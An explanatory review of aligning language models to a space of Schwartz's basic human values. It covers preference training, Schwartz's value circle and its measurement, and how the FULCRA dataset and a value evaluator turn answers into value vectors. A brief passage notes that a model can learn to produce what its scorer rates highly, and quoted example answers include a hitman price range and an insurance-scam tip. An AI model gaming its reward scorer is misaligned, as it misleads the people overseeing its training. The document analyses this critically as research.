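# Basic value dimensions as a space for aligning language models with human values

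## What does it mean to align a language model in a space of values?

Value alignment means making artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, researchers usually state this aim in broad terms like "helpful" and "harmless", or leave it implicit in people's choices between pairs of answers. Since 2023, some researchers have proposed stating it as a target position in a space where each axis is a basic value from psychology. Basic values are broad, lasting goals, such as security, benevolence or achievement, that guide a person's choices across situations. A model's answers also have a position in this value space, and training or steering should bring them closer to the target.

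In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do, and a normative part, which values, if any, people should encode. He also points out that "value" is a placeholder for several different things: a user's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences a better-informed person would have, a person's interests, and values proper. These differ in practice, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for but not what he wanted.

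Aligning a language model involves choosing values and training the model to follow them. A value space gives engineers a quantity to train on and everyone else a vocabulary for debating which values to choose.

### How training on preferences works

A language model first learns to predict how a text continues, so at that stage it tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a model at this stage with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then continues with text about an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, adjusting its parameters until its output is more like those examples. A fine-tuned model answered the same prompt in two sentences.

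Examples alone are not enough, because nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. But people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, and learning from human preferences uses these judgments. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established the standard method at OpenAI with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers for fine-tuning, then ranked answers that the models had produced. They preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

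The rankings are used to train the language model indirectly, through a reward model, which is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, researchers usually assume that a person prefers A with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Since the probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

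Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is an algorithm that uses the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO changes the language model's parameters in small, limited steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) combined a reward model with PPO three years before Ouyang and colleagues did.

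The procedure has many components, and a badly trained reward model can spoil every later step, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. For any reward, a formula gives the model that would best satisfy it without straying too far from the starting model, and this formula can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. DPO can therefore train the model without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, by raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

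By 2026, preference training was one of several training stages. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. There is no such check for whether an answer is too deferential or not caring enough, so values are still addressed in the preference stage.

### What models are usually aligned to

The best-known statement of the goal is that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). Ouyang and colleagues, who adopted it from Askell and colleagues, explained that the model should help users solve their task, should not fabricate information or mislead, and should not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. HHH is still the common default. *Model vs. User* (October 2026), a study of whose values prevail in long conversations, describes alignment as still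 aimed largely at shared goals of this kind.

"Harmless" is too broad to label data with, so developers break it down into lists of risk categories, such as hate speech, discrimination, financial crime, violence, drugs and weapons, and privacy violations. Annotators check answers against the list. In a third approach, nobody writes the goal down. Annotators pick the better of two answers, and the pattern in their choices becomes the goal.

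*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers to see how often alignment researchers say what they mean by values. The team coded 79 percent of the papers as neither defining nor describing values, 82 percent as using preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 percent as naming no specific group of people whose values the model should follow. The sample was drawn from work that cites four well-known publications on preference training and HHH, so a high share of preference-based papers was likely from the start. Two readers judging whether a paper defined value at all also agreed only about 75 percent of the time, which is not far above chance when most papers get the same answer. Still, the percentages are high enough that the overall pattern probably holds.

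Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

Even real preferences can differ from values. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), a preference depends on how someone currently understands the options, while a value is supposed to be what the person cares about underneath. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that preferences should not be the target of alignment. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for values. For example, a person who picks the shorter of two medical answers might value their time, distrust the longer answer, or simply be tired, and the recorded choice would be the same in each case.

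### Three complaints

The first full proposal for a value space grew out of dissatisfaction with these goals. In *Value FULCRA*, a November 2023 preprint from Microsoft Research Asia and Renmin University of China, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) objected to existing alignment goals on three grounds, which they called clarity, adaptability and transparency. They kept the same three in the expanded version published at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2024).

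Clarity is the requirement that a goal be an unambiguous, precise and comprehensive proxy for human values. Yao and colleagues cite the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that the purpose we put into a machine had better be the one we really desire. They argue that current principles fall short because each covers a limited number of scenarios and the principles can conflict. For example, when a user asks for something dangerous, helpfulness favours an answer that harmlessness rules out, and HHH contains no rule for choosing between them. A list of basic values may not do better, since Schwartz's theory, the psychological theory that Yao and colleagues adopt, arranges ten values in a circle in which opposite values conflict. But a value space can be used to specify which value should give way, and by how much.

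Yao and colleagues want an alignment goal to be adaptable, meaning that it keeps working across cultures and as contexts, norms and model capabilities change. A risk list records the harms its compilers had noticed when they wrote it, often with one culture in mind. The researchers' example of a gap in such lists is workplace manipulation. A user tells a model that his boss wants extra work over the weekend and says he plans to work hard, and the model commends him and offers tips on efficiency. No risk list the researchers knew of had a category for this, but they could still describe the answer by the values it supports and opposes. They also suggest that basic values can help to foresee new risks. One case they chose themselves is weak support for that, because describing a harm someone has already pointed out is easier than finding a new one.

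The complaint about transparency is that a reward model returns a low score without a reason. Yao and colleagues want to trace a risky answer to the values behind it, so that people can check the judgement and correct it. A reader learns more from a set of scores on named values than from one number. But another model will usually have to produce those scores, and the explanation can be no more trustworthy than that model's assessment of the answer.

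Smart and colleagues make some of the same criticisms from outside this line of work, mainly that researchers seldom say whose values they mean. They would look to anthropology for a remedy rather than to a fixed list of universal values.

### One format for answers, models, cultures and goals

Yao and colleagues represent answers, models, cultures and alignment targets in the same format, a value vector with one number for each basic value. An answer gets +1 for a value it supports, −1 for a value it opposes and 0 where there is no clear connection. A model's vector is the average of the vectors for many of its answers. A culture's vector weights each value by how much its members care about it, which researchers can estimate from surveys. The target vector might come from a group of experts, a country's survey results or one user's questionnaire. Alignment then means reducing the distance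 between the model's vector and the target. Their training method, BaseAlign, turns that distance into a reward.

Although the two vectors share a format, a number in an answer's vector represents whether the text supports a value, while a number in a culture's vector represents how important people say that value is to them. Subtracting one vector from the other assumes that these quantities belong on the same scale.

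Yao and colleagues illustrate the idea with two answers to the question "How much do hitmen cost?" Answer A warns that hiring a hitman is illegal and can have serious consequences, then explains how someone in danger could get help. Answer B gives a price range of $200 to $2500 depending on the complexity of the job, and the longer version in their preprint also mentions extras such as poison. They label A as supporting conformity, security and benevolence. They label B as supporting achievement, because it completes the user's task, but opposing conformity and security.

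A preference dataset would record only that A is better than B, and a risk list would classify B as violence. The vectors show which values the answers differ on, and they can be compared with any target. The table adds two targets invented for illustration and omits six values that are zero in every row.

| | Achievement | Benevolence | Conformity | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
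| Answer B | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Cautious target | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Task-first target | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If distance is the number of entries that differ, answer A is at distance 0 from the cautious target and answer B is at distance 4, so training would favour A. From the task-first target, A is at distance 4 and B is at distance 2, so training would favour B, the price list. The labels and the arithmetic are the same in both cases, so the choice of target determines which answer training favours.

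The value labels describe what a text supports or opposes. A model could produce answer A because it learned a stock refusal, so the labels don't justify Yao and colleagues' claim that the contrasting values explain the "underlying motivation" of the two answers.

Parts of the proposal existed by 2023. Researchers had labelled human writing with Schwartz's values in datasets such as ValueNet, which covers everyday social scenarios, and Touché23-ValueEval, which includes religious and political arguments. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how researchers used such text to train classifiers that identify a short passage's stance toward each value. Others had given psychological questionnaires to GPT-3 and ChatGPT and scored the replies as if a person had written them. Yao and colleagues found neither approach sufficient, because the datasets contain what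 people write in ordinary discussion, while alignment needs labels on what models write, including under hostile questioning, and because a model's questionnaire replies can change with the wording of the prompt. Yao and colleagues instead labelled the models' own answers and used the result as a training target.

### Three claims to keep apart

The proposal bundles together three claims that could be true or false separately.

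Aligning a model in a value space assumes, among other things, that different judges, human or machine, would assign roughly the same vector to the same answer, and that rephrasing the questions would not much change the model's average position. The idea of common coordinates for people and models has spread. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) computed ten-number vectors for 106 models from their replies to 242 survey items. Yao and colleagues instead infer a model's position from free-form answers, and the two methods may not give the same result.

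Another claim is that training can bring a model closer to a target value profile. A smaller distance after training is not enough to show this, because the model that measures the distance may also have supplied the reward, and a language model can learn to produce what its scorer rates highly. The evidence must also include behaviour that the scorer did not judge. Another question is how long the change should last. *Model vs. User* objects that fine-tuning toward a value profile fixes the profile at training time, which leaves little room for users with different values.

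The remaining claim, that a point in the space is a good goal, does not follow from success with the other two. Yao and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that someone could use the same method to align a model with malicious values. In an essay published four years before BaseAlign, Gabriel describes a "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like later. A target vector that anyone can swap seems to put that thesis into practice. Gabriel doubts the thesis because the methods used to build a system may limit the values it can take on. A system that maximises a reward suits moral theories that add up good outcomes better than theories of rights. A right is supposed to hold however much good would come of breaking it, and it is hard to see which number in a target vector would express that.

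## What does Schwartz's theory say about human values?

Yao and colleagues took their axes from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Universals in the content and structure of values*, Schwartz (1992) asked what human values are about, whether a comprehensive set of them exists, whether they mean the same thing to different groups of people, and how they relate to one another. He proposed ten values arranged in a circle. Psychologists have since tested this model in dozens of countries, and the circular arrangement has held up better than the boundaries between the ten values.

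### What counts as a basic value

Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, varies in importance, and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) counts security and independence as values, but not thirst or a preference for blue ties. People hold many values and give some priority over others, which matters because most choices serve some values at the expense of others.

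Earlier researchers had mostly compiled lists of values. Milton Rokeach, whose survey Schwartz built on, drew 36 from the literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits. He aimed for wide coverage because he had no theory for deciding which values to include. Schwartz started instead from three requirements of any human life: people have biological needs, they have to coordinate with one another, and their groups have to survive. People must be able to talk about these requirements to meet them together, and in Schwartz's account values are the terms they use.

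Schwartz traces conformity, for example, to the needs for coordination and group survival, since both depend on people restraining impulses that would hurt others. Self-direction comes from a biological need for mastery and from the need for autonomy in dealing with others. Hedonism and stimulation come from biological needs alone, tradition from the need for group survival alone, and security and benevolence from biological needs, coordination and group survival together. Part of his case for universalism applies only once people meet outsiders, see that groups depend on one another, and notice that natural resources are scarce.

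These derivations are plausible but not strict, and someone else might have derived a different list from the same requirements. Schwartz considered an eleventh value, spirituality (the goal of finding meaning in life), but doubted that it followed from these requirements. He reports in *Basic Human Values* that researchers in 18 countries added survey items for values they thought were missing from their own culture's point of view. The added items correlated as expected with the existing ten values, and no new value emerged. This is decent evidence against a large gap, though it covers only values that somebody thought to add.

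The table lists the ten values in order around the circle. The last column gives the narrower values into which *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided them.

| Higher-order group | Basic value | Central goal | Narrower values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Freedom of thought; freedom of action |
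| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Undivided |
| Openness to change and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Undivided |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Undivided |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance over people; control of resources |
| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Safety of one's surroundings; stability of society |
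| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social norms | Following rules; not upsetting people |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Undivided |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one is often in contact with | Caring for one's group; being dependable within it |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Understanding and protection for all people and for nature | Justice for all; protection of nature; tolerance |

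The last column gives 17 values, counting the undivided ones. The refined theory has 19 because it also includes face and humility. Face means protecting one's public image and avoiding humiliation, and lies between power and security. Humility means recognising one's insignificance in the larger scheme of things, and lies between the conservation and self-transcendence groups.

To choose the divisions, Schwartz and colleagues looked for signs of them in data from 344 earlier samples in 83 countries. They considered splitting achievement into success and competence, but found no consistent split. Dividing security proved useful because it revealed a difference that a single score would have hidden. In Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for the stability of society strongly predicted the belief that immigration has bad consequences, while concern for personal safety did not predict it.

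### What the circle asserts

Openness to change (independence and new experience) lies opposite conservation (order, self-restraint and the preservation of the past). Self-enhancement (a person's own success and dominance) lies opposite self-transcendence (concern for the welfare of others).

Two values are close together on the circle when one action can serve both, and far apart when pursuing one gets in the way of the other. Power is next to achievement because both involve social superiority and esteem, and stimulation is next to self-direction because both involve interest in novelty and mastery. Achievement conflicts with benevolence because someone pursuing personal success is likely to neglect people who need help. Tradition conflicts with stimulation because accepting inherited customs leaves less room for novelty.

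Schwartz compares the circle of values to the colour circle, in which red shades into orange without a boundary. He wrote in 1992 that his division of the circle into ten values was arbitrary and that a better one might replace it. The four groups, the ten values and the 19 values are therefore different ways of dividing the same continuum, and researchers can use whichever suits their purpose. The theory specifies only the order of the values. Schwartz and colleagues caution that the distances between values may be unequal, although drawings of the circle show them evenly spaced. The value directly opposite another in a drawing is therefore not necessarily the one it conflicts with most.

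The circle also predicts how values correlate with other variables. In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), Schwartz gives the example of religiosity. Its correlation is usually highest with tradition and falls in both directions around the circle to its lowest point at hedonism. Anyone who knows which values have the highest and lowest correlations with an attitude can predict the rough order of the others.

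In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people answered a values questionnaire and said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated positively with hedonism and universalism and negatively with conformity and tradition. Schwartz had expected the negative correlations because conformity and tradition emphasize established norms. When correlations do not rise and fall smoothly around the circle of values, as the theory predicts, Schwartz takes this as a sign that several motives are at work. That may often be right, but it makes the prediction harder to refute.

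### Two ways of asking

In the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), respondents rate 56 or 57 abstract values, such as "equality" or "wealth", as guiding principles in their lives. Each value comes with a short explanation. The scale runs from 7 (supreme importance) down to 0 (not important), with −1 for anything opposed to the respondent's values. Respondents first choose their most and least important values, which gives them fixed points for rating the others. The survey takes up to 20 minutes and relies on people having put their values into words and being able to report them. It worked less well with adolescents and people with less education.

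The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures people's values without mentioning values. Each item describes a person in a sentence or two, such as "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism or "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" for conformity. Respondents rate how much this person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). People tend to rate most values as important, so the scale has finer steps at that end, with four options for similarity and two for difference.

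A 40-item version of the PVQ measures the ten values, and the latest version, the PVQ-RR, has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values. The European Social Survey uses a 21-item version. The survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), which contains the proposal for this version, argues that surveys usually inferred values from separate sets of questions on religion, work or politics, which gave a piecemeal picture.

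### Scoring one respondent

Suppose Marta answers a shortened PVQ with two portraits for each value. On self-direction she answers 5 and 6, so her raw score is 5.5. Her average across all 20 answers is 5.0. Researchers subtract a person's own average from each of their raw scores, which they call centring.

| Value | Raw score | Centred score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Stimulation | 4.5 | −0.5 |
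| Hedonism | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Achievement | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Power | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Security | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Conformity | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Tradition | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Benevolence | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| Universalism | 5.0 | 0.0 |

Marta's centred score shows that power is her lowest priority. Her raw score of 4 alone would make power seem fairly important to her, because it means that people who want power are "moderately like" her.

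Centring keeps each person's values in the same order, but it can reverse a comparison between two people. Suppose Tom rarely gives high ratings, averaging 3.0 overall and 3.5 on power. Marta's raw score on power is higher than his. After centring, Tom's score of +0.5 is higher than Marta's −1.0, because power ranks above average among his values and last among hers.

The right comparison depends on why Marta's numbers are higher. Schwartz and colleagues attribute such differences largely to answering habits, such as agreeing readily or wanting to look good, and centring removes them. Schwartz adds that researchers usually want to know a value's relative priority, because people act on trade-offs between values. But if Marta really does care more than Tom about nearly everything, centring removes that difference too.

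Centring also creates some of the apparent conflict between values. It makes each person's ten scores sum to zero, so a higher score on one value has to come with lower scores elsewhere. When the ten scores have equal variance, the average correlation between them is exactly −1/9, whatever values people hold.

### Does the circle appear in real data?

Researchers usually test the circle with multidimensional scaling, which maps survey items according to how their ratings correlate. Two items are placed close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly, and far apart if they do not. Researchers then check whether the items for each value lie together and whether the values follow the predicted order. Items on opposite sides of the map need not be negatively correlated; their correlation only has to be lower than that of other pairs.

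By 1993 Schwartz had collected 97 samples from 44 countries, with 25,863 respondents, mostly schoolteachers and university students. He noted that these samples tested the theory only in contemporary literate cultures. In a later overview, he reported evidence for the same structure in samples from 67 nations.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19 values with 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. At least 17 of the values had their own region of the map in 80 percent of the samples. One part of the predicted order failed. The researchers had placed universalism next to self-direction and benevolence beyond it, but universalism and benevolence were reversed in all 15 samples, except for the tolerance part of universalism in three. The maps came from uncentred answers, so centring cannot have produced the circle.

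In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) later tested the theory on a much larger sample of 53,472 people. They found all 19 values in the theorised order on the pooled map. By then, the theorised order seems to have had benevolence next to self-direction, as in the 2012 data. The study was therefore a fair test of a corrected prediction on new people, but it did not confirm the order proposed in 2012.

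Schwartz and Cieciuch also compared each group's map with the pooled one. All 49 groups passed the usual threshold for similarity on the first of the map's two dimensions, and 40 passed on the second. Of the other nine, Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed. The pooled map was an average of these same groups, so the comparison measures how far they agree with one another, not how well each fits the theory. Most groups were convenience samples that researchers had recruited for their own projects. Still, such a mix of people, languages and methods should have made a common structure harder to find.

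The groups also had similar priorities. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism tended to rank high, and power and tradition low. The median centred score was +0.79 for caring for one's group and −1.40 for dominance over people. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, had earlier found much the same agreement, and recommended comparing a group's priorities with this common ranking to see which are distinctive. A profile with benevolence at the top and power at the bottom fits many cultures, so it does little to distinguish one from another.

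### From values to behaviour

Schwartz says that one of the defining features of values is that they motivate action. The findings on immigration and gay rights show only that people's stated values correlate with their stated views on these issues. People who like to appear consistent could produce part of that correlation without acting on either answer. Showing a link between values and behaviour requires a record of what people do.

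Circumstances also affect whether people act on their values. Schwartz gives the example of parents with dependent children, who avoid risky activities even if they value excitement. Circumstances can also change the values themselves. People in jobs that give them freedom of choice come to value self-direction more, and people who suffer economic hardship give more weight to security and power. When a value correlates with a way of life, either may therefore have influenced the other, and a value score probably predicts a broad pattern of behaviour better than a single act.

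### Criticisms and replies

Neighbouring values are hard to tell apart. Knoppen (2009), in *Schwartz's Theory of Human Values*, reports that early tests with confirmatory factor analysis separated the ten values poorly. This method checks whether the answers fit a model in which each item measures one specified value. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that researchers using the 21-item PVQ could separate only seven values and had to merge some neighbours. Yet Schwartz's own summary says that maps from the same questionnaire separated all ten in 79 percent of samples. The two methods set different standards, because a researcher can draw a curved boundary around a group of items on a map, while a factor model also fits worse when an item partly measures a neighbouring value.

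Schwartz and colleagues reply that a continuum should produce some overlap. They also attribute the problem to Schwartz's choice of items, which had to cover every side of a broad value, so answers to them did not agree closely. Narrower values with more similar items were meant to fix this and largely did. Reliability measures how closely a person's answers to items for the same value agree, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It averaged 0.57 for the ten values in the 21-item PVQ and 0.76 in the PVQ-RR.

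But some narrow values are hard to measure. Humility met even a modest standard of reliability in only four of the 49 groups. Achievement and the two kinds of power were hard to separate in about half the groups, especially in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people facing scarcity may have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest. If so, the number of useful axes may depend on whose values researchers measure.

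Comparing scores across cultures raises a different problem. If the thermometers in two cities have degrees of the same size but different zero points, we can compare how much each city has warmed since yesterday, but not which city is hotter. In all 49 groups, the items for most values were related to those values with about the same strength, which corresponds to degrees of equal size. The zero points did not match for any of the four higher-order groups of values. Schwartz and Cieciuch conclude that researchers may compare how values correlate with other things, but should not compare countries' average scores.

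The claim that the order of priorities within each country remains comparable across countries is only partly convincing. If a translation makes the tradition items easier to agree with, both tradition's score and its rank in that country will rise. A target vector built from national survey averages has the same uncertainty.

Self-report is a third source of doubt. The PVQ reduces it by describing other people and asking respondents how much each person is like them, so respondents need not have a theory of their own values. Asking how much the person is like them, rather than how much they are like the person, is meant to keep their attention on the goals in the portrait. Respondents can still recognise that "likes to tell others what to do" is unflattering. Centring removes a general tendency to give high ratings, but not a reluctance to admit to a particular value.

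### What this means for a ten-dimensional space

The ten basic values are not independent. A person's score on tradition gives some information about their likely scores on conformity and stimulation. The circle of values can be mapped in two dimensions, but two numbers are not enough to recover a person's full profile. Centring also removes one degree of freedom. The centred scores sum to zero, so any nine of them determine the tenth.

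Correlations between values affect how to measure the distance between two value profiles. Suppose one profile differs from a target by +1 on both power and achievement, and another by +1 on both power and universalism. The straight-line distance to the target is √2, or about 1.4, for both. But people who value power more tend to value achievement more and universalism less, so the second combination is much less common. Mahalanobis distance takes these correlations into account. For two values with variance 1 and correlation ρ, it is √(2/(1 + ρ)) in this example. With invented correlations of +0.5 between power and achievement and −0.5 between power and universalism, the distances are about 1.2 and 2.0.

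In Yao and colleagues' example, an answer listing prices for hitmen conflicted with both conformity and security, which belong to the same higher-order group. A distance that counts each value separately may therefore penalise the answer twice for much the same thing. A target of +1 on all ten values gives no value priority over another, because subtracting the mean leaves a zero for each.

The circle is also based on differences between people. People who rate tradition higher than average tend to rate stimulation lower than average. These correlations do not show what would happen if one person came to value tradition more, because a pattern across people may not hold within one person. For example, the fastest typists may make the fewest mistakes, even though any typist who speeds up will make more.

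Schwartz's theory is about individuals as well as patterns across people. He derived the circle from conflicts that individuals face when they act, and he writes that people everywhere experience conflict between openness and conservation (Schwartz, 2022). The maps agree with that account, but upbringing and circumstances could produce similar maps by giving people different sets of priorities, even if no one felt torn between them. To find out whether changing one value changes the others within a single person or language model, researchers have to change that value and measure the rest.

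## How is a model's answer turned into a value vector?

Psychologists find out a person's values by asking about them. Placing a language model in the same space from its ordinary answers requires judging which values each answer supports. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 for most of this labelling in FULCRA, their 2024 dataset of about 20,000 answers with value vectors. They then trained a smaller model, the value evaluator, to score new answers. Later studies found that models can usually identify roughly which values a text expresses, but their labels often differ on which neighbouring value it expresses, how strongly, and whether it expresses any value at all.

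### Collecting the answers

Most of FULCRA's questions are adversarial, written by people to provoke harmful answers. Yao and colleagues sampled 8,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset that sorts questions by type of risk, and 1,700 from a survey of trustworthy language models. These questions often involve security or conformity but seldom hedonism or stimulation, so the researchers had GPT-4 write about 6,000 more.

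GPT-4 first listed 15 topics for each value, such as work-life balance for hedonism. Models tend to refuse questions about themselves and often give a neutral description instead of an opinion, so the new questions call for advice, comments or choices. One is whether someone should choose a well-paid job with long hours or a lower-paid one with more time off.

This produced about 16,000 questions. The answers came from Alpaca-7B, Llama 2, Vicuna, GPT-4 and Gemini, and some questions have two answers from Alpaca.

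### From 54 items to ten values

Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 label narrower items, which are easier to understand, instead of the ten values themselves. For self-direction, these items include privacy, curiosity and choosing one's own goals. The prompts list 54 of the 58 items in the version of Schwartz's theory they used, leaving out wisdom and three items that don't belong to any single value (meaning in life, self-respect and inner harmony). GPT-4 labels each item +1, −1 or 0, the same scale used for each value in the final vector.

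In an example from the prompts, a parent asks how to put a tracker on a daughter's phone, and the model explains how to install a tracking app. The answer opposes independence, freedom of action and privacy, which all belong to self-direction, because the tracker limits the daughter's freedom. It also strongly supports family security. Its vector therefore has −1 for self-direction, +1 for security and 0 for the other eight values.

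The conversion loses some detail. GPT-4 chose from four labels, which distinguished values central to an answer from those in the background, but the final vectors use only three labels. Yao and colleagues don't say how they score an answer that supports one item and opposes another under the same value. For example, advice to publish an ex-partner's messages might support freedom of action and oppose privacy.

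### Five prompts and a vote

GPT-4 may label the same answer differently when its instructions change, so Yao and colleagues used five versions of the prompt. One has GPT-4 pick out all the relevant items at once, another splits the items into two groups, and a third has GPT-4 go through them individually. The fourth tells GPT-4 that it is an expert in psychology and sociology, and the fifth changes the order of the items. For each value, the most common of the five labels goes into the vector.

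A disagreement score measures how far the five versions differ from the majority:

θ = (1/5) Σⱼ Σᵢ |vᵢ − vᵢⱼ|

Here vᵢ is the majority label for value i, and vᵢⱼ is the label for that value from version j of the prompt. Suppose an answer is labeled +1 for security by three versions and 0 by the other two. The two labels that differ from the majority add 2 to the sum. If benevolence splits the same way and the labels for every other value all match, the sum is 4 and θ is 0.8.

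When θ is above 0.8, three human annotators revise the labels and agree on a final vector. The answer with two split values would narrowly avoid this review. If GPT-4 makes the same mistake with all five versions of a prompt, the labels also agree, and θ cannot detect the mistake.

The annotators had at least a master's degree in psychology or a related social science and had studied Schwartz's theory. They saw GPT-4's majority labels and worked through 25 to 30 answers an hour.

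### How reliable are the labels?

Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 and the human annotators label 200 answers from scratch. GPT-4 was up to 90 percent consistent when given the same prompt repeatedly, and about 75 percent consistent across different prompts. The annotators were about as consistent with one another as GPT-4 was across prompts, or somewhat less.

The annotators then reviewed GPT-4's majority labels. On answers with θ below 0.8, all three accepted more than 85 percent of the labels, and at least one accepted about 92 percent. On answers with more disagreement, all three accepted only 75 percent. The score therefore helps find the labels that need checking.

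These figures probably make the labels look better than they are, since it is easier to accept a proposed label than to arrive at the same one independently. The annotators agreed with one another more after seeing GPT-4's labels, either because the labels helped them or because they deferred to GPT-4. Percentages of agreement also count every shared 0, so two judges who find most values irrelevant will agree often, even if they disagree about the few values that matter in an answer.

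### The value evaluator

Labelling every new answer with five GPT-4 prompts would be slow and expensive, so Yao and colleagues trained DeBERTa-Large, a much smaller model than Llama 2, to predict the labels. The model takes the definition of one value, the question and the answer as input, and returns a number from −1 to +1. Running it once for each of the ten values gives the full vector.

For example, a user who describes himself as an insurance scammer asks for ideas, and Alpaca suggests tripping over a loose brick. The evaluator scores this answer at about −0.98 on security, conformity and benevolence, and −0.03 on universalism.

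The evaluator was trained on Alpaca's answers to BeaverTails questions and matched 87.0 percent of the labels on test answers. It matched 83.3 percent on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 85.4 percent on questions from another dataset. It therefore seems to work beyond the model and questions it was trained on, though each figure comes from a single training run.

### What does 87 percent accuracy mean?

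The overall accuracy is the plain average of ten accuracies, which range from 71.1 to 98.1 percent. The table compares the evaluator with OPT-1.3B, the weakest of the five models that Yao and colleagues tried for this task.

| Value | Items in the prompts | Evaluator accuracy (%) | OPT-1.3B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 2 | 98.1 | 95.3 |
| Stimulation | 3 | 95.9 | 94.3 |
| Hedonism | 3 | 95.8 | 95.1 |
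| Power | 5 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
| Universalism | 7 | 91.2 | 56.4 |
| Achievement | 5 | 84.6 | 77.0 |
| Self-direction | 7 | 82.8 | 68.9 |
| Conformity | 8 | 80.4 | 65.4 |
| Security | 7 | 77.5 | 56.9 |
| Benevolence | 7 | 71.1 | 63.9 |

If 95 percent of the labels for tradition were 0, a model that always returned 0 would be right on tradition 95 percent of the time. Yao and colleagues did not report this baseline, but several signs suggest that it is high for tradition, stimulation and hedonism.

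OPT-1.3B does about as well as the evaluator on stimulation and hedonism, and nearly as well on tradition, but far worse on universalism and security. It is unlikely to understand pleasure that much better than justice. In the 2023 preprint by Yao and colleagues, five different models all scored between about 93 and 96 percent on stimulation, hedonism and tradition, but between 58 and 72 percent on security. Those three values also have the fewest items, so an answer has fewer ways to get a label other than 0. The evaluator's training data also did not include the 6,000 questions that GPT-4 wrote to bring out more hedonism and stimulation.

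Most of the labels for these values are therefore almost certainly 0. The evaluator may still have learned something about tradition, where it makes fewer than half as many errors as OPT-1.3B. That comparison is rough, though, because OPT-1.3B scored only 84.6 percent on tradition with a different output layer.

Without these three values, the evaluator's average falls to 82.9 percent. Its accuracy is lowest on benevolence, security and conformity, which matter most for safety. If errors on different values were independent, about 24 percent of the vectors would be correct on all ten values. Errors probably cluster in difficult answers, so the true share may be higher. Most of the labels used to measure accuracy came from GPT-4, so a prediction counted as correct can repeat one of GPT-4's mistakes.

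### Do safe and unsafe answers separate?

Yao and colleagues plotted the value vectors of 500 answers from FULCRA in two dimensions. They report a clear boundary between safe answers, which tend to support security, conformity, benevolence and universalism, and unsafe ones, which tend to oppose them. Particular risks also cluster together. For example, illegal activity is associated with security, and bias and toxicity with universalism.

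The picture uses t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar vectors close together. The gaps between clusters may not reflect distances in the original space. A stronger test would use only the vectors of new answers to predict whether those answers are safe, and would report how often the predictions are wrong.

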